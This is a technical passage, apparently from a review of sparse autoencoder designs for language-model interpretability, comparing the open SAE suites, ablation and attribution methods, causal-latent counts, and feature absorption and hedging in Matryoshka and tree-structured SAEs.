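This loss has a drawback for ablation because it doesn't tie a latent's value to the amount of its direction in $x$. Suppose a feature has strength 10 and the model's output is the same for any strength of 6 or more. A latent value of 6 then gives the same output as a value of 10, with a smaller L1 penalty. Ablating that latent would leave 4 units of the feature in the original activation. The variant that also reconstructs later layers limits this mismatch but doesn't remove it at the SAE's own layer.

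More recent work mixes the two targets. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train SAEs on squared error first and then fine-tune a few of them with

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Its purpose is to bring the KL term to the same size as the reconstruction error, so that $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. With $\beta = 0$ the loss is the ordinary squared error, and with $\beta = 1$ both targets count equally. Because the squared error stays in the loss, the latents' values remain tied to the activation.

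### Which designs the open suites use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so researchers often run their interventions on suites that others have released. Google's first Gemma Scope suite, from 2024, consists of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its successor covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and combines several of the ideas above. McDougall and colleagues again use JumpReLU, but they replace the linear penalty with one that aims at a chosen sparsity $L_0^\star$:

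$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\|z\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

This lets JumpReLU users set L0 in advance, which is TopK's main practical advantage. The developers' post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that all models in the suite use a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. They also use a second penalty on latents that fire very often, which prevented the high-frequency latents seen in earlier JumpReLU SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives the suite's target L0 ranges as roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. If researchers found different causal effects in the two Gemma suites, they could not attribute the difference to the nested loss, because the language model and the penalties also changed.

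Other developers have made different choices. *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes Llama Scope, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, as both "TopK-style" and JumpReLU, which is consistent with training SAEs with TopK and then converting them to a fixed threshold. The same study uses ReLU SAEs for Mistral-7B, so the oldest design is still in use. *DLM-Scope*, from 2026, uses TopK SAEs for diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right.

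*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with an L0 of 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with SAEs for attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. This second suite uses public training data, whereas *Qwen-Scope* and both Gemma suites use proprietary data.

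Reconstruction scores from different suites are hard to compare, even at equal L0. Language models have *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that account for much of the total variance and can therefore distort the share that an SAE appears to explain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recalculates the unexplained variance of 44 released SAEs excluding these values. For one Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 38, the unexplained variance rises from 22.6% to 23.8%. This correction is small, but it is more than half the size of the gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK at a similar L0. The suites also prepare their data differently. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each activation before encoding it, Gemma Scope leaves out start-of-text and end-of-text tokens, and *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations above an unspecified size.

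## How many features affect the output, and how narrowly

Ablating a causally faithful latent should change only the predictions that depend on its feature. Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on text inside quotation marks and makes a closing quotation mark more likely. Ablating it should change the probability of a closing quotation mark but hardly affect that of a word like "banana". Researchers can compare SAEs by how narrow their latents' effects are and by how many latents have a noticeable effect. They can measure both without first deciding which concept each latent stands for.

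### Sparsity of ablation effects

The OpenAI researchers measured narrowness on TopK SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At a given token, they ablated the latents one at a time and recorded how each ablation changed the model's *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. They did this for 16 positions, from the ablated token onwards. Adding the same amount to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they subtracted the median change at each position. The result for each latent is a long vector $\delta$ with $V \times T$ entries, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $T = 16$ positions. Its score is

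$$s = \frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)^2$$

If an ablation changes $m$ entries by the same amount $c$ and leaves the others at zero, the L1 norm is $mc$, the L2 norm is $c\sqrt{m}$, and the squared ratio is $m$. The score is therefore the share of logits that the ablation effectively changes. A vector of random, normally distributed numbers scores about $2/\pi$, or 64%.

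Ablating latents gave scores of 10–14%. Ablating a residual-stream channel, one of the 768 numbers in the activation, gave 60%, meaning the effects were almost as spread out as random numbers. Latents have much narrower effects than channels, but a score of 10% still corresponds to about 5,000 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position.

The ablation effects became narrower as $k$ grew, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$. With that many active latents for 768 dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct well by using the directions of greatest variance, and many of its latents then fire on a large share of tokens. Below $k = 512$, the trend runs against the usual preference for sparser SAEs. But a larger $k$ also made the latents harder to describe with token patterns, so choosing $k$ only for ease of description would sacrifice some narrowness.

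Gao and colleagues varied only $k$ and the number of latents in this test and did not include a ReLU SAE, so the result doesn't show that TopK latents have narrower effects than ReLU latents. Since changing $k$ alone changes the score, a fair comparison would also have to hold L0 equal. The score doesn't measure how large an effect is or which tokens it changes, so an ablation that slightly changes fifty unrelated tokens scores better than one that strongly changes a hundred related ones.

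*SCALAR* (2025) compares two designs on how sparsely their latents interact with each other. For pairs of SAEs around the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a variant called the Staircase SAE beat TopK by 38.7% on the benchmark's relative score. It did worse on the raw score because its latents have more connections to begin with. The ranking therefore depends on how the score is normalised.

### Attribution patching

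Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut mentioned earlier, estimates the effect of ablating every latent at once. For one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and compute the output of interest $m$, such as the log-probability of an answer.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g = \nabla_x m$ at the SAE's layer. It gives the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation moves in any direction.
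3. For each latent, take the dot product $g \cdot d_i$, the rate of change along that latent's decoder direction. One matrix multiplication does this for the whole dictionary.
4. Multiply by the change in the latent's value. In zero ablation the value goes from $z_i$ to 0, so the estimated effect is $-z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$.

If a latent has the value 4 and $g \cdot d_i$ is 0.05, the estimated effect of ablating it is $-0.2$. To replace the latent's value with its value $z'_i$ on another prompt, we need a second forward pass to compute $z'_i$, and the estimate becomes $(z'_i - z_i)(g \cdot d_i)$.

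Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with a latent's value. Suppose that $m$ depends on a latent's value $z$ as $\tanh(z)$, which levels off near 1. At $z = 4$ the slope is only 0.0013, so attribution patching predicts that ablation will lower $m$ by 0.005, but ablation actually lowers it by almost 1. Attribution patching can therefore miss a latent whose ablation has a large effect, if small changes in its value have little effect.

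### Counting causal latents

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used attribution patching to test whether wider SAEs contain more latents that affect the output. They wanted to estimate a property of the language model that they call *causal dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in an activation that the output depends on. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. They define

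$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big], \qquad \kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\bar\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, scaled to sum to 1. If the output depends equally on $r$ directions and not at all on the others, then $\kappa = r$.

Computing $\Sigma$ exactly takes too many backward passes, so the researchers counted causal latents instead. Each latent's score is the average size of $z_i\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$ over 200 prompts of general text, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after patching. A latent counts as causal if its score passes a fixed threshold. They did this for Gemma Scope SAEs with similar L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. From the narrowest SAE, with 16,384 latents, to the widest, with about a million, the number of latents that fire grew by a factor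 of 15.6, while the number of causal latents grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427.

Fitting a curve that levels off to the four widest SAEs gives a $\kappa$ of about 1,990, out of the model's 2,304 dimensions. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the largest possible value. Several latents can share one direction, so the number of latents is at best a rough guide to the number of directions. Sarkar and Deka treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

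They also compared designs. In one experiment, they made the dictionary 16 times wider. In another, they correlated how often a latent fires with whether it counts as causal.

| Design | Growth in causal latents at 16 times the width | Correlation of firing rate with being causal |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1.32 | +0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 1.43 | not reported |
| ReLU | 1.56 | negative |
| Gated | not reported | negative |
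| P-anneal | not reported | negative |

The negative correlations lie between −0.70 and −0.10.

In every design tested, most of the extra latents in a wider dictionary fall below the threshold. But we can't rank the designs by causal faithfulness from the growth figures, because slow growth in TopK could mean either that a narrow TopK SAE already contains most of the causal latents or that widening it adds little of use. Sarkar and Deka also set the threshold so that the top 2% of latents in the narrowest SAE would pass, which is 328 of 16,384 for any SAE of that width. They therefore got 328 again when they calibrated the threshold separately for Gemma-2-9B.

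The differences between designs, such as the gap between 1.32 and 1.56, are also small compared with the instability of the count. In the main experiment, the count fell from 328 to 171 before it rose, so its growth over a 16-fold increase in width is 1.5, 3.2 or 8.3 times, depending on which of the three narrowest SAEs one starts from. L0 affects the count even more. In the standard Gemma Scope SAEs, where L0 varies with width, the count rose to 28,801, almost 88 times its starting value.

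The measured growth also depends on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did so for only three. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of causal latents grew 21.4 times, faster than the number of latents that fire. An appendix reports growth of 4.0–4.7 times for every threshold from a quarter of the original to four times it, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's figure of 12.3 times at 0.3 times the original.

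A more serious problem for comparing SAEs is that the score predicts the effects of ablation poorly. Its rank correlation with exact activation patching was 0.84 over 1,000 latents and above 0.95 among the top 5%. But its correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the latter is not significantly different from zero. The reported p-value of 0.01 for zero ablation implies a sample of only about fifty latents. A latent can therefore count as causal even though removing it has little effect, so the score is weak evidence that a latent is necessary.

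Sarkar and Deka also replaced the trained encoder with a random one. The number of causal latents rose from 328 to 3,040, because nearly every latent then fired and pushed the activation along a decoder direction that affects the output. A higher count of causal latents therefore does not show that an SAE is better.

The score is more useful for finding latents for a known task. Marks and colleagues identified 56 latents that Pythia-70M uses for subject–verb agreement at one layer, and 55 of them were in the top 5% by attribution score on agreement prompts. Using the score on general text found only 4% of them. Attribution scores depend heavily on the prompts, so a count from general text may miss most of the latents that matter for a particular behaviour.

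Sarkar and Deka call the positive correlation for TopK structural, because the TopK rule ties how often a latent fires to how large its values are, and the attribution score is sensitive to those values. This explanation doesn't require a causally better dictionary. The negative correlations are harder to explain this way. The score averages over all prompts, so a latent that rarely fires can score highly only if its effect is large when it does fire.

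### Choosing latents by activation or by intervention

Most experiments first pick a few latents, often the ones whose activity best predicts a concept, and then intervene only on those. In the test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, linear probes predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradient estimates. Guessing would get about half right, but the probes scored lower because they often predicted exactly zero, which the researchers counted as wrong.

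These zeros arose because the probe covered only the last token of the prompt, whereas the ablation removed the latent at every token but the first. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents picked by a statistical importance method had a noticeable estimated effect even though the probe predicted practically none. Almost none of these latents fired on the last token. Averaging over all positions corrected most of these misses, but the probes still overestimated the effects.

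Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Here $\rho$ is the change the probe predicts and $\alpha$ is the gradient estimate. The term $s$ arises because the output responds nonlinearly, so a slope fitted across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. The term $e$ arises because a latent may be most active on the prompts where the model is most, or least, sensitive to it. The term $c$ covers everything that varies with the latent but that the intervention does not change.

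In their example for $c$, two numbers in the activation are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, so $\rho = 1$ for an edit that raises the first by one unit. The edit doesn't change the output, so $\alpha = 0$. The same can happen in an SAE when two latents usually fire together, as many pairs do in dictionaries where features have split or absorbed one another.

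The selection method also affects which latents an experimenter finds. The researchers selected up to ten latents per task using one set of prompts, then ablated them together on another. Ablating latents chosen by attribution had larger average effects than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. Attribution did better than the statistical importance method in three of the four models and worse in Gemma-2-2B.

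This complicates any comparison of designs that picks latents by their activity. Suppose an experimenter takes the latent that best correlates with a concept from a TopK SAE and from a ReLU SAE, ablates both, and sees a larger effect with TopK. The TopK dictionary may contain a latent that carries more of the concept, or the ReLU dictionary may contain an equally good latent that the correlation missed. Guo and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because they used one SAE per model. The same problem affects choosing latents for steering.

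A safer procedure is to choose latents by attribution on some prompts and confirm the choice with real ablations on others. This procedure is also biased, towards latents with large effects on the chosen output, regardless of what else they affect. It can help establish necessity, but isolation needs a separate test.

### Attribution as part of training

Attribution can also guide which latents an SAE keeps. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a Matryoshka SAE, keep its most influential latents, and build the next SAE around them. For latent $j$ at one token, the score is

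$$|z_j\,(g \cdot d_j)|$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the language model's next-token loss. They take the 99th percentile of this score over many tokens, so that a latent with rare but strong effects can still rank highly. They then keep the smallest set of latents that makes up 90% of the total, considering only latents from the smallest nested portion of the dictionary. The next SAE starts with the encoder directions of these latents and keeps them frozen, while everything else, including the whole decoder, starts afresh.

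After seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. The researchers then trained new SAEs around this core. As a check, they also trained one around 197 random directions. That SAE gradually stopped using the random directions, whereas the SAE with the selected core kept using its core throughout training.

On *SAEBench*, the new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several metrics, most clearly on absorption and on a test that changes one fact about a city. Their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main comparison, the new SAEs could also use extra active latents, because their core latents didn't count toward the usual limit. The researchers reduced the budget for the remaining latents in proportion to the size of the core, but in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, this removes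 two from a budget of 640 and none from a budget of 20. A second set of SAEs, with the normal limit on all latents, showed similar trends, so the extra latents probably don't account for the whole improvement.

It is not yet known whether the 197 latents are more causally faithful. Martin-Linares and Ling selected them with a gradient estimate and note that ablation would measure their importance more directly. Only the encoder directions carry over from one SAE to the next. A core latent may therefore detect the same thing in two SAEs but have a different decoder direction in each, so that ablating or steering it has different effects.

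### Ablating latents across contexts in three designs

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They ablated latents in ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs from *SAEBench*, all with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and measured the language model's own output.

Their first experiment used four tasks that the model has to solve from the prompt. In the copying task, a random sequence of words reappears, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. In the labelling task, the model learns from examples which label goes with which trigger words. The other two tasks are completing rules about invented words and translating single words. For each task and SAE, the researchers selected latents that were active on the last token of at least 90% of the prompts, with a similar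 requirement across prompt templates. They ablated the selected latents together at that token and left the reconstruction error in place. As a control, they ablated the same number of other latents with similar firing rates and activation values.

The table gives the model's accuracy after ablation, with the average for the control latents in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100%, because the researchers kept only prompts the model answered correctly.

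| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5 latents: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4 latents: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 25 latents: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9 latents: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14 latents: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 78 latents: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22 latents: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20 latents: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27 latents: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14 latents: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16 latents: 66.0% (97.5%) |

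The two newer designs, TopK and Matryoshka, did much better than ReLU on necessity. On every task, ablating their latents did far more damage, usually with fewer latents ablated. The controls make it unlikely that this is merely because their latents fire often or have large values.

The activation function is only one possible reason for the difference, since the SAEs also differ in sparsity. The researchers also chose the latents by their activity, so the ReLU dictionary may contain more important latents that the 90% rule missed. The TopK and Matryoshka latents overlapped more between tasks than the ReLU latents did. For TopK, the copying and labelling sets shared 40% of their combined latents, while no two ReLU sets shared more than 13%. Some of the damage may therefore come from latents that serve many tasks.

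The second experiment tested whether ablating one latent changes the output in the same way in different contexts. For each context $i$, the researchers recorded the change in the logits and scaled it to length one, which gives a direction $v_i$. The average similarity over all pairs of $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A latent counted as having a single consistent effect if $C$ was at least 0.8. Latents with a lower $C$ were checked for looser patterns, such as effects that vary but stay within a few dimensions.

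Among latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 5 of 7,715 ReLU latents, 14 of 1,167 TopK latents and 6 of 1,750 Matryoshka latents had a single consistent effect. Effects confined to a few dimensions were more common, occurring in 1,078 ReLU latents (14.0%), 424 TopK latents (36.3%) and 530 Matryoshka latents (30.3%). Ranking the designs by count instead of percentage reverses their order. The percentages cover only latents with measurable effects in enough contexts. They also depend on how many latents the selection method picked, and it picked far more from the ReLU SAE.

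Only 3 of the 239 latents from the four prompt-based tasks had a single consistent effect. An effect that varies isn't necessarily a flaw, because a latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

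## Features for the first letter of a word

Spelling offers a simple test for absorption because the first letter of a word is easy to verify. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" can fail to fire on some words that start with S, while a more specific latent carries the information instead. Absorption makes an SAE sparser without making its reconstruction worse, so a design can have a better frontier between sparsity and reconstruction but less faithful latents.

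### The spelling task

Most of these experiments use Gemma-2-2B. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The researchers read and edit the activation at the token for the last word, here "dog". They score the model's answer with

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the logit of the correct capital letter and the sum covers the other 25 letters.

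As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token. For each letter they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's, using Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE's latents recognised first letters as well as the probes did. In very sparse SAEs, the latents rarely fired on words that didn't start with their letter but missed many that did. In less sparse SAEs, they missed few words that started with their letter but fired on many that didn't.

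One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that fires on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" and its variants fires instead. The second latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its value is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

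Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. Ablating the "short" latent lowered $m$ by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and ablated only the remainder, the effect disappeared. An experimenter who ablated the "starts with S" latent on this word would have seen no change and could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the first letter.

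### Splitting and absorption

Absorption is easy to confuse with *feature splitting*, where several latents in a wide dictionary divide a feature that a narrower dictionary represents with one latent. In a layer-0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless, since an experimenter can find both latents and ablate them together.

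But splitting doesn't always follow distinctions the model makes. Makelov and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, generated data from two clusters and found that a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. They also found a two-valued property in GPT-2 small, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Ablating such a property completely would require finding all of its latents.

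To count absorbed words while allowing for ordinary splitting, *A is for Absorption* uses the following procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. On these words, estimate the effect of ablating each latent with integrated gradients, a variant of attribution patching that adds up gradients along a path instead of using a single one.
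4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 logit.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including ReLU and TopK SAEs that the researchers trained on Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the average rate reached about 0.35 and rose with both width and sparsity.

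These rates are probably too low, because the procedure misses words where several latents share the letter or where the main latent fires weakly. But Shi and colleagues object that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and never estimated the false positive rate. The procedure also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word itself has no effect.

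### Why sparsity favours absorption

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors. The parent feature $p$ represents "starts with S", and the child feature $c$ represents "is the word *short*". Suppose 30% of inputs contain $p$ alone, 10% contain $p + c$, and the rest contain neither, so the child never appears without the parent.

A faithful dictionary has one latent with direction $p$ and one with direction $c$, and its reconstruction is perfect. Exactly one latent fires on 30% of inputs and both fire on 10%, so L0 is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

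Alternatively, the child latent can have the direction $p + c$, with the parent latent firing only when the child is absent. The parent latent does this if its encoder direction is $p - c$, which has a dot product of 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent fires on each of the 40% of inputs that contain any feature, so L0 is 0.4. This dictionary would rank above the faithful one on a frontier plot.

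On an input with $p + c$, ablating the parent latent of the faithful dictionary removes $p$ and leaves $c$. In the absorbed dictionary, ablating the parent latent removes nothing, and ablating the child latent removes both features. Steering with the parent latent works equally well in both dictionaries because its decoder direction is $p$ in each, so a steering test could miss the absorption.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They give the parent latent the encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and the child latent the decoder direction $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. With the probabilities above, the average L1 penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is

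$$0.3 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta)$$

so it falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.4 as absorption increases. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. If training keeps it at length one, the child latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, and the penalty is about 0.44. That is still less than 0.5.

The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that training always ends in absorption. But small SAEs trained on artificial data did learn absorption. So did a BatchTopK SAE, although it has no sparsity penalty. Absorption frees a place among its active latents, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else, so changing the activation function doesn't remove the cause.

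Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment where the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it didn't fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Ablating this latent would remove about a fifth of the parent feature in the first case and none in the second.

### How the nested loss resists absorption

A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from the first portion of its dictionary alone. Suppose this portion, or *prefix*, contains only the parent latent. On the 10% of inputs with $p + c$, the faithful parent latent reconstructs $p$ but misses $c$, for a squared error of 1. The absorbed parent latent doesn't fire on these inputs, so it misses both, for a squared error of 2.

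| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the prefix | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The nested loss adds the two errors, so absorption now increases the total error by 0.1. If each active latent in the full dictionary adds $\lambda$ to the loss, absorption also reduces the sparsity penalty by $0.1\lambda$, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. At a higher $\lambda$, activating a latent for a feature of strength 1 would increase the loss, because it would remove only 1 unit of squared error.

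This protection works only if the parent latent is in an earlier portion of the dictionary than the child latent. If both are in the smallest portion, every term of the loss includes both, so absorption does not increase the loss.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature can appear only if its parent does. When a child latent fired, its parent latent stopped firing in a ReLU SAE but kept firing in a Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions also closely matched the true feature directions.

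The same difference appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had a latent for each name and a general latent for female words that still fired on both.

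### Hedging

The nested loss has a cost of its own. In the example, the prefix never reconstructs $c$, so the SAE can reduce the prefix error by mixing a little of the child into the parent latent's direction. Let this direction be $p + \varepsilon c$, and keep the latent's value at 1. On inputs with $p$ alone, the extra $\varepsilon c$ is an error in both the prefix and the full dictionary. On inputs with $p + c$, the prefix now misses only $(1 - \varepsilon)c$, and in the full dictionary the child latent supplies the rest. The summed error is

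$$\underbrace{0.3\,\varepsilon^2 + 0.1\,(1 - \varepsilon)^2}_{\text{prefix}} + \underbrace{0.3\,\varepsilon^2}_{\text{full dictionary}}$$

The derivative $1.2\,\varepsilon - 0.2\,(1 - \varepsilon)$ is zero at $\varepsilon = 1/7$, where the error is about 0.086. The error for the faithful direction is 0.1, so training leads to the mixture.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and showed that it isn't specific to Matryoshka SAEs. It can occur whenever an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. The paper calculated the loss of an SAE with one latent, using the same probabilities of 30% and 10%, and found that it was lowest for a direction between $p$ and $p + c$. Adding an L1 penalty didn't move the minimum. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative component of the second. With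 two latents for two merely correlated features, the SAE learned both correctly.

Hedging weakens isolation on every input where the latent fires, while absorption makes ablation fail completely on some inputs and work cleanly on others. On an input with $p$ alone, ablating the hedged parent latent removes $p$ but also subtracts $c/7$, which wasn't there. On an input with $p + c$, it removes the parent and a seventh of the child. Steering with the latent also adds some of the child.

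To measure hedging in SAEs trained on a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. In one case, the new latent was for stylesheets in web pages, and the existing latent that lost the most to it was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

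Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't disappear at 65,536. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so changing the width can't remove both. The smallest portion of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was strong.

The researchers' proposed remedy is to give the smaller portions less weight in the loss. With weight $\beta$ on the prefix error, the minimum in the example moves to

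$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta}{4\beta + 3}$$

At $\beta = 0.25$, the parent latent contains a sixteenth of the child instead of a seventh. But the prefix error also prevents absorption, and lowering $\beta$ weakens this effect proportionally. In an artificial example with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 balanced hedging and absorption almost perfectly. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all of them. The best one left some hedging with the most common child and some absorption of the rarest.

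On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five nested portions, giving each portion a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAEs scored better than both an ordinary Matryoshka SAE and a plain BatchTopK SAE on splitting, sparse probing and one of two concept-removal tests, and absorption stayed low. Scores on the other concept-removal test were better with larger fractions, and the researchers could not explain why. None of these scores measures the language model's output, so it is unclear whether the rebalanced latents also have cleaner effects on it.

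Shi and colleagues make the more basic objection that a language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that mixes them would represent the model accurately. The nested Matryoshka loss also imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary, whether or not the model uses one.

### Absorption scores by design

*SAEBench* includes an absorption test for comparing designs, but it doesn't use ablation. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation step so that the test would also work in late layers and detect partial absorption. Let $u$ be the direction of a letter's probe, so that latent $i$ contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot u$ to the letter. The score for a word is

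$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \cdot u}{\sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \cdot u + \sum_{i \in M} z_i\, d_i \cdot u}$$

where $M$ contains the main latents for the letter and $A$ contains other latents with positive contributions. A word scores 0 if the main latents already account for the whole letter direction in the activation. The default settings put no lower limit on the contributions in $A$, so many tiny ones can raise the score as much as one specific latent that has taken over. The test also assumes that the model uses the probe's direction, which the ablations on "short" had checked.

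Bussmann and colleagues used the *SAEBench* evaluations to compare designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one main latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Both SAEs use the same activation function and training data, so the nested loss probably caused the difference.

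Among the other *SAEBench* designs, ReLU had the worst absorption, and p-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption than gated SAEs, even though gated SAEs recover more of the loss. BatchTopK, the best design on the frontier at low L0, still had an absorption rate near one half. The newer activation functions reduce absorption compared with ReLU, but by much less than Matryoshka's nested loss does. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, while a higher L0 reduced it. These rankings come from Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in the smaller Pythia-160M, which they attribute to its weaker handling of concepts such as spelling.

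*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka SAEs with designs that learn explicit links between parent and child latents. HSAE and Tree SAE allow each latent at most one parent, while the paper's own design, the adaptive graph SAE, allows several. It repeatedly identifies which latents are parents of which, splits each child's decoder direction into parts along its parents and a remainder, and moves the parental parts back to the parent latents. In the worked example, the child's direction would change from $p + c$ to $c$, and the parent latent would fire on child inputs again.

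The table gives their absorption scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | L0 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 50.0 | 51.4% |
| Matryoshka | 50.0 | 12.7% |
| HSAE | 50.0 | 10.2% |
| Adaptive graph | 50.1 | 9.2% |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.1% |

Sparser SAEs had more absorption in both *A is for Absorption* and *SAEBench*, so Tree SAE's low absorption score is unlikely to be due to its lower L0, as Shen and colleagues suggest it might be. However, Tree SAE had the lowest automated interpretability score of the five.

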